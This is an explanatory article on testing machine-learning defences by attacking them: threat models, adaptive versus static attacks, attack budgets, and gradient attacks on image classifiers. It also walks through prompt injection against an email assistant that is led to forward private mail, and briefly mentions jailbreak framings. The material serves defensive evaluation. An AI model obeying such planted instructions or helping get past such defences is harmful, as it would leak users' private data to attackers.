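# Testing machine-learning defences by attacking them before deployment

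## Why a defence is tested by attacking it

Machine-learning systems sort email, read medical scans, answer questions and carry out tasks on people's computers, and some people stand to gain when these systems go wrong. A defence is any change to a model, its training or the system around it that is meant to make attacks fail, such as a filter on a chatbot's replies or a special way of training an image classifier. Developers usually test a defence before release by attacking it themselves. The field that studies both attacks and defences is called adversarial machine learning.

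An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed the standard example. A good classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but labels an altered copy, which looks the same to a person, as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini acknowledged that no one gains from this particular error, but the same weakness also occurs where errors matter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists stop signs that classifiers mistook for speed-limit signs.

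Language models brought two more terms. A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a language model to do what its developer has forbidden. One well-known family presents the forbidden request as a bedtime story that a relative used to tell. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one email, from a stranger, contains instructions meant to make the assistant forward private messages. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, make the same distinction between a malicious user and a malicious third party who targets an honest user. The two attacks call for different defences. A model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing, but refusing under prompt injection would fail the honest user, so the model has to ignore the planted instruction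 and still finish the summary.

*Membership inference* means working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients of its HIV clinic, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. If the hospital trains under a strict limit, including the neighbour's record barely changes the probability of producing any particular model, so a snoop can learn little about the neighbour from the result. A *red team* is a group of people or models that a developer assigns to attack a system to find its weaknesses before outsiders do. A bank about to release a chatbot might pay ten people to spend a fortnight trying to get other customers' balances out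 of it.

### What each side has to show

The designer of a defence starts from a *threat model*, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, what the attacker can change, and what counts as success. The designer then claims that every attack within that threat model fails, while an attacker needs only one that succeeds to refute the claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls robustness a "negative goal", one that requires evidence that no such attack exists.

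Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so cannot tell this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search might find the failure quickly. If a capable adversary cannot cause a failure, bad luck probably will not either, which is why worst-case tests also interest people who do not expect an attack.

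The two claims can go into one formula. Let $D$ be the defended system and $x$ a test case, such as one image or one forbidden request. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, and $\mathcal{S}$ the much smaller set that a tester has actually run. Write $s_D(a,x)=1$ if attack $a$ succeeds on case $x$, and $0$ if it fails. The true risk is then

$$R(D)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{T}} s_D(a,x)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{S}} s_D(a,x)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{S}\subseteq\mathcal{T},$$

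where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over test cases. The inequality holds because adding attacks to a set can raise the maximum and can never lower it. Whatever number a test produces is therefore a lower bound on the risk (give or take the sampling error that comes from using a finite number of cases). The designer would like an upper bound, and no list of failed attacks supplies one.

The maximum over attacks is taken for each request before averaging over requests. This order matters when different attacks succeed on different requests. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 requests, with no overlap. Reported separately, each has an attack success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can pick the better attack for each request succeeds on 80.

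Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set out a version of this formula for image classifiers, with the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) in place of the zero-or-one success. They call the gap between the two sides *obscurity*. A model has high obscurity towards an attack if the attack misses many of the model's adversarial examples. Obscurity is as hard to compute as the true risk, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and Uesato and colleagues measured that bound for several published defences. One of them, a network that cleans up images before they reach the classifier, had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one. Another fell from 75% to below 10%. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them,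 looked worse than these two on the original evaluations, at 47%, but it held up best because the stronger attacks lowered its accuracy only slightly.

A failed attack is some evidence that a defence is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on the attack. In a made-up example, one defence in ten is sound, and a tester's attack misses the hole in an unsound defence 90% of the time. If the attack fails, the probability that the defence is sound rises only slightly, from 10% to about 11%. If the attack instead misses 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability to about 69%. Only an attack that never misses would raise it to 100%, and nobody has such an attack except for problems small enough to search exhaustively.

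Reports of failed attacks rarely estimate that miss rate. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) assess it by planting adversarial examples where the attack should find them. They replace only the last layer of the defended classifier, training the new layer to separate points close to a clean image from points on the edge of the region that the attacker may reach. Once the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example. They then run the attack from the paper that proposed the defence. If it cannot find examples that certainly exist, its failure against the real defence is only weak evidence that the defence works. The original attacks failed this check for eleven of thirteen published defences. Later work had already broken nine of those eleven, and stronger attacks broke the other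 two when Zimmermann and colleagues investigated them.

The same problem appeared in text a year later. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two published attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot with some safety training, letting each attack change up to 30 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads). The attacks drew toxic text from Vicuna in at most 8% of test cases, whereas one of them had reached 84% on GPT-2, an older model with no such training. The experiment could not show whether safety training had protected Vicuna or the attacks were too weak, because the best available attacks failed in cases that the researchers had set up so that brute-force search guaranteed an adversarial input existed.

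Attack tests are still useful. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before deployment can close off many routes and make an attack take more resources than most would-be attackers will commit. They add that most defences lack any provable guarantee, so an organisation with a lot at stake may need measures besides testing. That seems right, and it gives tests a more modest role than most papers on defences do.

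### Where attack and defence mirror each other

Neither an attack nor a defence can be described without the other. A designer who says only that a classifier is "robust" has made a claim that is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of guacamole. To make the claim falsifiable, the designer needs a threat model, which is a description of an attacker. Measuring robustness also requires an attack, because the only number a tester can report is the success rate of some attack. Conversely, Zimmermann and colleagues point out that an attack's strength depends on the classifier it targets, since a method that defeats one classifier may fail on another whose internals happen to hinder the search.

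The second sense is that the same work serves both attackers and defenders. A program that searches for adversarial examples can be used to attack a model, to measure how well it resists attack, or to generate training data, as in adversarial training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompt injection against language-model agents, borrows the term *purple-teaming* from cybersecurity, where attackers are the red team and defenders the blue team. In purple-teaming, developers collect successful attacks and then train the model to resist them. It is disputed whether researchers as a whole now produce too many attacks for the good they do, but the case for some attack research follows from the formula, since a defence's risk can't be measured without running attacks against it.

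The symmetry does not extend to the burden of proof. One working attack refutes a designer's claim, and anyone can check the refutation by running the attack, but even a thousand failed attacks do not establish the claim. In a few minutes of his conference talk, Carlini refuted a defence that had appeared at a leading security conference and had presumably taken its designers months. The defended classifier had 92% accuracy on clean images. The designers' own attack should have lowered that figure, but it raised accuracy to 100% on the images in the demonstration. Carlini reasoned that if moving in one direction made the classifier better, moving in the other should make it worse. He changed one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

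There is less agreement on how much a critic should have to show. By custom, a critic has to produce a working attack. Zimmermann and colleagues think this is too much to require. They compare a defence to a purported theorem, whose proof can be rejected by finding a faulty line, without proving the opposite. They argue that the default assumption should be that a defence is not robust, and that a demonstrably weak evaluation should count as no evidence. The custom's one advantage is that a working attack settles the matter, whereas a defence with a bad evaluation may still turn out to be good. But the rule Zimmermann and colleagues propose is safer for a reader deciding whether to rely on the defence.

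Attackers also have the advantage of moving second, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in the title of their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*. Once a designer deploys a defence, attackers can study it for as long as they like. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a growing imbalance after deployment, because the attacker learns from every attempt while a fixed defence does not adapt to the attacker.

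Defenders can respond to an attack by retraining the model, blocking accounts or watching for suspicious sequences of queries. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) build defences that also revise their own responses during an attack. They find that these active defences add protection that hardening the model cannot, but that attackers who adjust to the responses get past any active defence that stays fixed. A successful attacker keeps the advantage only until the defender's next update, but people get hurt in the meantime, and whoever approves a release has to judge the defence as it stands on that day.

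### Assuming that the attacker knows the defence

If the attacker moves second, a tester needs some assumption about how much the attacker will have learned by then. Cryptographers have long used one that dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second rule, the system must not require secrecy, and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that, in the modern reading, security should rest on the choice of key alone, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public. Claude Shannon later expressed the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system".

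A leaked secret has to be replaced, and changing a key takes minutes, while changing a design may take years. Designers should therefore plan as though the enemy already had the design, although the principle does not require anyone to publish it.

Carlini and colleagues applied the rule to machine learning in 2019. A tester should assume that the attacker fully understands how the defence works, even if the attacker cannot see inside the model. The defender may keep a small piece of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. For example, the system may draw new random values for each input, provided that the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

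Companies keep their safeguards confidential, which slows attackers down. But if a defence survives a test only because the red team did not know about it, the result holds only until an employee talks or a patient outsider works the mechanism out, and nobody can predict when that will happen. If the red team is given this knowledge, the result does not depend on secrecy, although better attacks may still overturn it.

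Kerckhoffs's principle covers what to assume about the attacker. The further proposal that designers should attack their own systems appeared in machine-learning security when the typical worry was still spam. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) starts from a flaw in the usual way of testing a classifier, which is to hold back part of the collected data and measure performance on it. This method assumes that data in operation will look like the data collected. Spammers deliberately break that assumption by finding out which words a filter looks for and misspelling them.

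Biggio and colleagues call the race that follows reactive. The attacker studies the classifier and finds a way around it, then the designer studies the new attacks, retrains the classifier or gives it new features, and waits for the next round. They proposed a proactive race, in which the designer plays both parts before deployment by working out which attacks are most likely, simulating them, measuring the damage and building countermeasures. By their account, the race still continues, but each round requires more time and skill from the attacker, so the system stays secure for longer and needs less attention.

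### A test that puts two defences in the wrong order

Overestimating all defences equally would do limited harm, since a buyer could still choose the best one, but uneven overestimates can also change the ranking. A *static attack* is a fixed attack, often from a public dataset, that testers run unchanged against every defence. In an invented example, a developer runs a set of old static attacks on two candidate defences, then pays a red team to study each defence and design attacks for it. The attack success rates below are measured per test case.

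| | Old static attacks | Tailored attacks | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 1% | 90% | 90% |
| Defence B | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Defence A looks ten times as good as defence B on the static test, but it is more than three times as bad against an attacker who responds to the defence and uses whatever works. Tuning a defence against the public dataset until the known attacks fail can easily produce something like A, because a defence can block every attack on a list without fixing the weakness they exploit.

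A could still be the better choice if most real attackers are lazy. Let $p$ be the share of attacks that are tailored. The expected success rate is $1+89p$ per cent against A and $10+15p$ per cent against B, so A does better when $p$ is below $9/74$, or about 12%. A developer who expects only copied, outdated attacks could defend choosing A. The share is unlikely to stay that low, however, because the first person to work out a tailored attack on A can post it, and lazy attackers can then copy it with no extra effort.

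The figures from the tailored attacks are also lower bounds on the risk. The red team has established that A is bad, since no further test can bring its risk below 90%. B's 25% is provisional, because a better attack might later raise it to 95%. The evidence favours B but doesn't prove that B is better.

Real defences often stop static attacks but fail against attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection that change the model's prompt. One marks off part of the text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The static attacks of a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adjusted its attacks to the target succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The team got past twelve language-model defences in total, including these two. *Defending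 against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against every type of defence it compared. A static test cannot predict the size of this increase, which affects how defences rank against adaptive attacks.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Most researchers now agree that a serious evaluation needs *adaptive* attacks, but they define the word differently. According to He and colleagues, the confusion comes from two research communities. In machine-learning papers, an adaptive attacker is usually one who knows about the defence. Security researchers use the word for an attacker who keeps interacting with the target and refines the attack along the way. To avoid the ambiguity, He and colleagues replace the word with two terms. A *defence-adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of how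 the defence works. In an *iterative-adaptive attack*, the attacker queries the defended system and uses the results to revise the attack.

An attack can be defence-adaptive, iterative-adaptive, or both. Suppose a filter blocks any message containing a word from a list. An attacker who has read the list and sends a single message that avoids every word on it is making a defence-adaptive attack without iterating. An attacker who has never heard of the list but keeps rephrasing until a message gets through is making an iterative-adaptive attack. An attacker who reads the list and also keeps rephrasing is doing both, and is normally the one to worry about.

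Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had earlier drawn much the same distinction, between "adapted" and "self-adaptive" attacks, comparing the adjustable parts of an attack to knobs. Adapting an attack to a defence means inventing new knobs, such as an image transformation that a similarity detector does not detect. Self-adaptation means turning the existing knobs until the settings are right. They thought that self-adaptation could be automated but that no one could yet automate the invention of new knobs.

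Membership inference provides a clear example of a defence-adaptive attack. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defences for tokenizers, which cut text into tokens for a language model, against an attacker who knows the defence and can change the statistic used to infer membership. One defence removes rare tokens from the vocabulary. At one setting, the best adaptive attack still had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.761, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Harsher pruning lowered the AUC to about 0.591 but removed roughly 115,000 tokens. The defence had removed one visible sign of membership but left others that an informed attacker could use.

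Iterative attacks rely on feedback, so their results depend on what the attacker can see. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes testing a system that gives an ordinary answer whether or not a planted instruction survives, so an attacker cannot easily tell if an attempt worked. The testers added a second model as a judge, which reported to the attacking model after each attempt whether the instruction had got through. This gave the attacker an advantage, but that was the right way to err in a test, because without the judge a low success rate might have meant only that the attacker lacked feedback.

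When a paper reports that a defence survived "adaptive attacks", the attacks may have been refined over repeated attempts or designed with knowledge of the defence. In many papers on language-model defences, the only adaptation comes from running a standard search program with its default settings. This is iterative, but Nasr and colleagues count it as a flawed evaluation because nobody has asked why the program might fail on this particular defence. Knowledge alone can also fall short, as when a red team understands the mechanism perfectly but gets only one attempt per test case. Attackers outside the laboratory can often combine knowledge with repeated attempts, so a defence tested against only one of these has faced only part of what its threat model allows.

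## Deciding what the attacker knows, can do and can spend

A threat model is precise enough to test if two people who read it would run the same kinds of attack and agree on which ones worked. Besides describing the attacker in general terms, it must therefore state the attacker's exact budget, how to decide whether an attack succeeded, and which attacks are out of scope.

### A threat model for an email assistant

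Suppose a company has built an assistant that can read a user's email and send messages, and the company wants to know whether a stranger could steal private mail by prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the threat model Google DeepMind uses for this attack on its Gemini models. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) assumes the attacker starts with only the victim's email address. The threat model below borrows from both papers, but its numbers are invented.

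| Part | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| What the test protects | Private details in the mailbox. Testers fill 200 test mailboxes with made-up ones, such as false passport numbers. |
| What the attacker controls | The text of one email to each mailbox. The attacker cannot change the user's request or the assistant's own instructions. |
| What the attacker knows | How the defence works, which tools the assistant has and what users typically ask, but none of the private details. |
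| Access while preparing | An ordinary account with the same version of the assistant, which shows replies and actions but no scores. |
| Budget | 1,000 runs of the assistant on practice mailboxes, and 24 hours on one graphics processor. |
| Success | The assistant sends a private detail to the attacker's address. Testers count the share of the 200 mailboxes in which this happens. |
| Exclusions | Stolen passwords, break-ins to the mail server, and harms other than leaks, such as deleted mail. |

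The made-up details keep real people's mail out of the test, and they let a program check whether an outgoing message contains the false passport number. Shi and colleagues use a similar automatic check, which counts an attack only if the model produces the command that would send the data out, with the private data in it and in the correct format. Their attacker prepares the injection on one set of invented conversations and the testers measure success on others, because a real attacker doesn't know what a victim's mailbox contains.

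The success line needs careful wording because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) splits an attack into stages: the assistant retrieves the email, the email gets past the defence, the assistant calls a tool, the assistant fills in the right details, and the attack as a whole succeeds. If the assistant never retrieves the email, the attack fails without testing the defence. The company can avoid crediting the defence with such failures by having every test user ask for a summary of all unread mail.

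Excluding an attack from a test limits what the result covers but doesn't imply that the attack is unlikely. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns or disguise their instructions in unusual encodings, so a good score is no evidence that a defence resists either. The company in the example has excluded the deletion of mail, which needs its own test if the assistant has permission to delete messages.

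Small differences in what the attacker knows, can do or can spend make scores hard to compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or attacker goals. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks evaluators who use adaptive attacks to state the model version, the configuration of the defence, the query budget and what the attacker observes.

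### What each level of access allows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. An attacker with full access has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can compute gradients. A gradient shows which small change to each part of the input would push the output towards the attacker's goal, so the attacker can concentrate on promising changes.

At the middle level, the attacker sees outputs with scores, such as the probability the model gave each possible next token. The attacker can use these scores to tell whether a failed attempt came closer to working. If a change to an email raises the probability of a forwarding command from 1% to 3%, the attacker keeps the change and tries another. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an automated attack that works this way. Many products hide their scores,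 but Shi and colleagues still test this level because attackers can often approximate the scores indirectly.

An attacker who sees only outputs learns much less from a failure. Usually, a person or a second language model reads the reply and rewrites the attempt. The attacker can also prepare the attack on a different model whose weights are public and hope that it transfers to the target. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tried this with a gradient attack against an open model standing in for a closed one, and succeeded in 15% of test cases.

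A defence sometimes looks better against an attacker with more access, even though that attacker can do everything an attacker with less access can. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the final version of Tulu 3, an open language model, a gradient attack succeeded in 54% of test cases within ten steps. An attack that wraps the request in ready-made templates, and needs no weights, succeeded in 90%. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this *hardness inversion* in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and treat it as evidence of an incomplete evaluation. A team that has the weights should therefore run the text-only attacks as well and report the highest success rate.

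Researchers usually call full access *white-box*, outputs-only access *black-box* and anything in between *grey-box*, but they use the labels loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. One paper gave its white-box attacker the training data, another did not, and a third used "grey-box" for an attacker much like the second's. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing the labels with a statement, for each component of the system, of what the attacker knows and whether the attacker can read or change it.

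### Counting what the attacker spends

Most budgets count queries, meaning runs of the attacked system. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) covers defences meant to stop a rival from training a copy of a model on its answers. It defines the threat model as a triple $(Q,D,P)$, where $Q$ is the number of queries, $D$ is the number of different prompts the attacker has, and $P$ describes what the interface reveals. If $Q$ is larger than $D$, the attacker can repeat some prompts after poor answers. The budget does not count computation on the attacker's own machines.

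Counting queries makes sense when the defender can see and limit them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks of the same type equal query budgets, because each query costs money and a run of suspicious ones may get the attacker noticed. But two attacks that make the same number of queries can need very different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. To reach a 50% success rate on Tulu 3, their gradient attack needed on average about 504 trillion operations per test case and the template attack about 26 trillion, although both stayed within ten steps. The gradient attack tries 128 candidate changes at every step.

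People's time is harder to count. One of the three industry cases in the study by Apruzzese and colleagues is a 2021 contest in which entrants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages (fake login pages) so that they still looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions, so the organisers ranked them by queries. The winners used 320, the third-placed entrant 608 and the fourth team 9,982. Ranking them by effort might have reversed the order. The winners were two specialists who finished on the last day, partly because they were waiting to see what others did. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, and the fourth team had probably automated most of its work.

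The query budget also shows how much one line of a threat model can change the meaning of a pass. Suppose that one in a thousand of the emails that an attacker would think of trying gets past the email assistant's defence, and that the attacker picks among them at random. The chance of finding at least one that works within $n$ queries is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

which is about 63% for the 1,000 queries in the table. If the company changes that line to 20 queries, the chance falls to 2%. The same assistant would probably fail the first test and almost certainly pass the second.

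If the defence withstood an attacker allowed 1,000 queries, that would be evidence about the defence itself, but the protection implied by a 20-query test depends just as much on whatever is supposed to stop the attacker after 20 tries, such as a monitor that blocks suspicious accounts. An attacker who can open 50 accounts gets 20 queries from each, or 1,000 in total. A company that wants to rely on the 20-query limit therefore has to test the monitor too.

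### The case for assuming the worst

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing at every level of access, because they want to know whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computing needed to break it, as encryption does, provided that current technology can't supply that much. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours doesn't qualify. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly argues that a defence has not become more robust if an attack takes ten seconds where it used to take one. It also argues that any convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

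Ehghaghi and colleagues, by contrast, think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than aim for perfect robustness. The disagreement is partly about how much an attack costs. If an attack takes only ten seconds, the time won't deter anyone. Renting processors for a day costs little compared with the value of a bank's secrets, but perhaps more than an attacker would pay to learn one person's holiday plans. Attackers can also spread the cost over many victims, so a budget based on the value of a single mailbox would be too small. Shi and colleagues worry most about such universal attacks, in which the attacker prepares one injection and uses it on many people.

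### The case for realistic attackers

Critics reply that hardly any real attackers resemble those assumed in worst-case tests, and the other two industry cases that Apruzzese and colleagues present support this view. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The first checks for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour typical of spammers. Only the fourth, which researchers usually attack, examines what a post contains. Blocked spammers normally can't tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer stops the rapid, repeated queries that many outputs-only attacks need.

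The remaining case is a commercial detector of phishing pages. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, and the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had blurred or cropped logos, restyled the impersonated company's name or left it out. None of this requires gradients, although Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page. The sample also misses any adversarial example good enough to make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, because it includes only pages marked as uncertain.

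Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers. Of these, 89% studied only neural networks, 63% used images, only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Apruzzese and colleagues still regard attackers with perfect knowledge as legitimate in research, but they want researchers to also estimate what an attack and a countermeasure would cost each side.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers apply a double standard by accepting attacks that rest on generous assumptions and then expecting a defence to withstand them without help from the rest of the system. They examine a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detector. The employee needs full access to the detector, which normally only the IT department would have. They estimate that the attack requires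 knowing about roughly 24,700 record requests, whereas a doctor would see about 140 in a week.

Realistic assumptions can also make the attacker stronger. Gilmer and colleagues looked at well over fifty papers on defences for classifiers. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade detection, because viewers will put up with it, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

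Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by which inputs they may submit. The tightest rule allows only changes that nobody can see. Looser rules allow any change that preserves the content, any input that would not arouse suspicion, or any input that carries a required payload, such as a working virus. The loosest allows any input at all. The researchers took the best defence for recognising handwritten digits under the standard rules and changed only the background of each image, with no limit on how much. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew random lines across the digits, which the standard rules forbid even though those rules give the attacker the model's weights. This attack needed no knowledge of the model and caused an error after a median of six queries.

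They also describe an attacker who submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes this easier. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissented on this point in a separate passage. He argued that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that designers should trade ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attacker to be present.

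Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put that trade into a formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

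$$c_a\,p\,A = z\,\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big].$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z=pA$. With 95% accuracy and an attack rate of 1%, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most applications have no immediate need for robust models, and that measures such as registration, restricted queries and audits are usually more worthwhile.

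That conclusion depends on the costs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then by the same formula, the robust model can give up almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as with fraudulent loans, and they make exceptions for governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on. They used their own judgement to rate how likely each attack is. They consider full-access attacks impractical against an average company, except after a break-in or when customers receive a copy of the product that they can take apart.

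### What has come to light since

Later observations still mostly show real attackers using simple methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends that red teams prioritise simple techniques and attacks on the whole system, because real adversaries are more likely to try them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical against network intrusion detectors, which outsiders cannot query.

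Google searched a public archive of billions of web pages for prompt injections. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, it found mostly experiments and pranks by individual website authors, which did not use the advanced techniques known from research. The search excluded social media, which Google left for a separate study, and the archive contains no private email, so the finding is only indirect evidence about the threat to an email assistant.

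Gradient attacks are still useful as tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same search with less guidance. A gradient attack can therefore approximate what a patient attacker could do with cruder tools. For language models, laboratory attacks have also become more like real ones, because many of the strongest attacks consist of ordinary writing. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text over gradient-based ones, which they find unreliable.

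Research practice has changed little in some fields. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that use data in tables, such as financial records. It found only 15 studies that checked whether an attack transfers to another model, as an outsider who can't query the target would need it to.

### Running and reporting both kinds of test

Testing against an attacker with full knowledge and a large budget helps a company decide whether it can rely on a defence for years, or whether it can publish a model's weights, since publication gives every attacker full access to the model. Testing against a realistic attacker helps it decide what to fix first and how much to spend. A company that runs only the realistic test may be unprepared when attackers improve, while one that runs only the worst-case test may spend its budget on gradient-based attacks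 and overlook simpler ones that phishers actually use, such as cropping logos.

Testers can report both by starting with a weak attacker and strengthening one line of the threat model at a time. Apruzzese and colleagues commend a study that took a similar approach, starting with attackers who did not know the system existed and then giving them more knowledge and power. Ehghaghi and colleagues show the equivalent by plotting attack success against the amount of computing used. A report for the email assistant might look like this, again with invented results.

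| Knows the defence | Access | Queries | Mailboxes that leaked, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Outputs only | 20 | 1 |
| Yes | Outputs only | 20 | 4 |
| Yes | Outputs only | 1,000 | 46 |
| Yes | Full | 1,000 | 120 |

The largest proportional jump comes from the query budget, so the company should next check whether its monitor stops people after 20 tries. The last row is also a reason to guard the weights. If the company published only the 0.5% from the first row or only the 60% from the last, its customers could not tell that the query limit or the secrecy of the weights mattered.

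## Fitting the attack to the defence: the case of image classifiers

Researchers worked out most of the method on image classifiers, where the threat model is simple to state. The attacker has the model's weights, may change each colour value in an image by up to a small fixed amount, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. The most common version uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and limits each change to 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

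As Gilmer and colleagues objected, few real attackers need to keep their changes this small. Researchers still use the rule partly because it reduces every result to a number that anyone can check. Another reason, given by Carlini and colleagues, is that robust accuracy measures progress that ordinary accuracy misses, since an attacker can often reduce a classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing even where it beats people on ordinary images.

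### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a search for the permitted image on which the classifier does worst. "Worst" means the highest loss $L(x,y)$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label $y$. Let $B$ be the set of all images that differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$ in every colour value. The attack starts at a random point $x_0$ in $B$ and repeats

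$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}L$ lists, for each colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the full step size $\alpha$. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For example, a colour value that was originally 100 may range from 92 to 108. If it now stands at 107 and the gradient is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. (The attack climbs the loss, despite its name. "Descent" comes from the habit of writing such problems as minimisation.)

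The sign of the gradient gives the best single step. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\delta^\top\nabla L$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\alpha$ in size, this sum is largest when every entry has size $\alpha$ and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so thousands of changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the loss. The approximation holds only close to the current image, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

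Small mistakes in this procedure can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defence whose designers had tested it with an attack that didn't take the sign of the gradient. The gradient of the usual loss can be close to 1 when a classifier is unsure and below 0.00001 when it is confident, so without the sign, the attack barely changed many images. It succeeded 8.5% of the time, against 32% for the same search with a loss whose gradient varies less.

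### Blocking the gradient without removing the weakness

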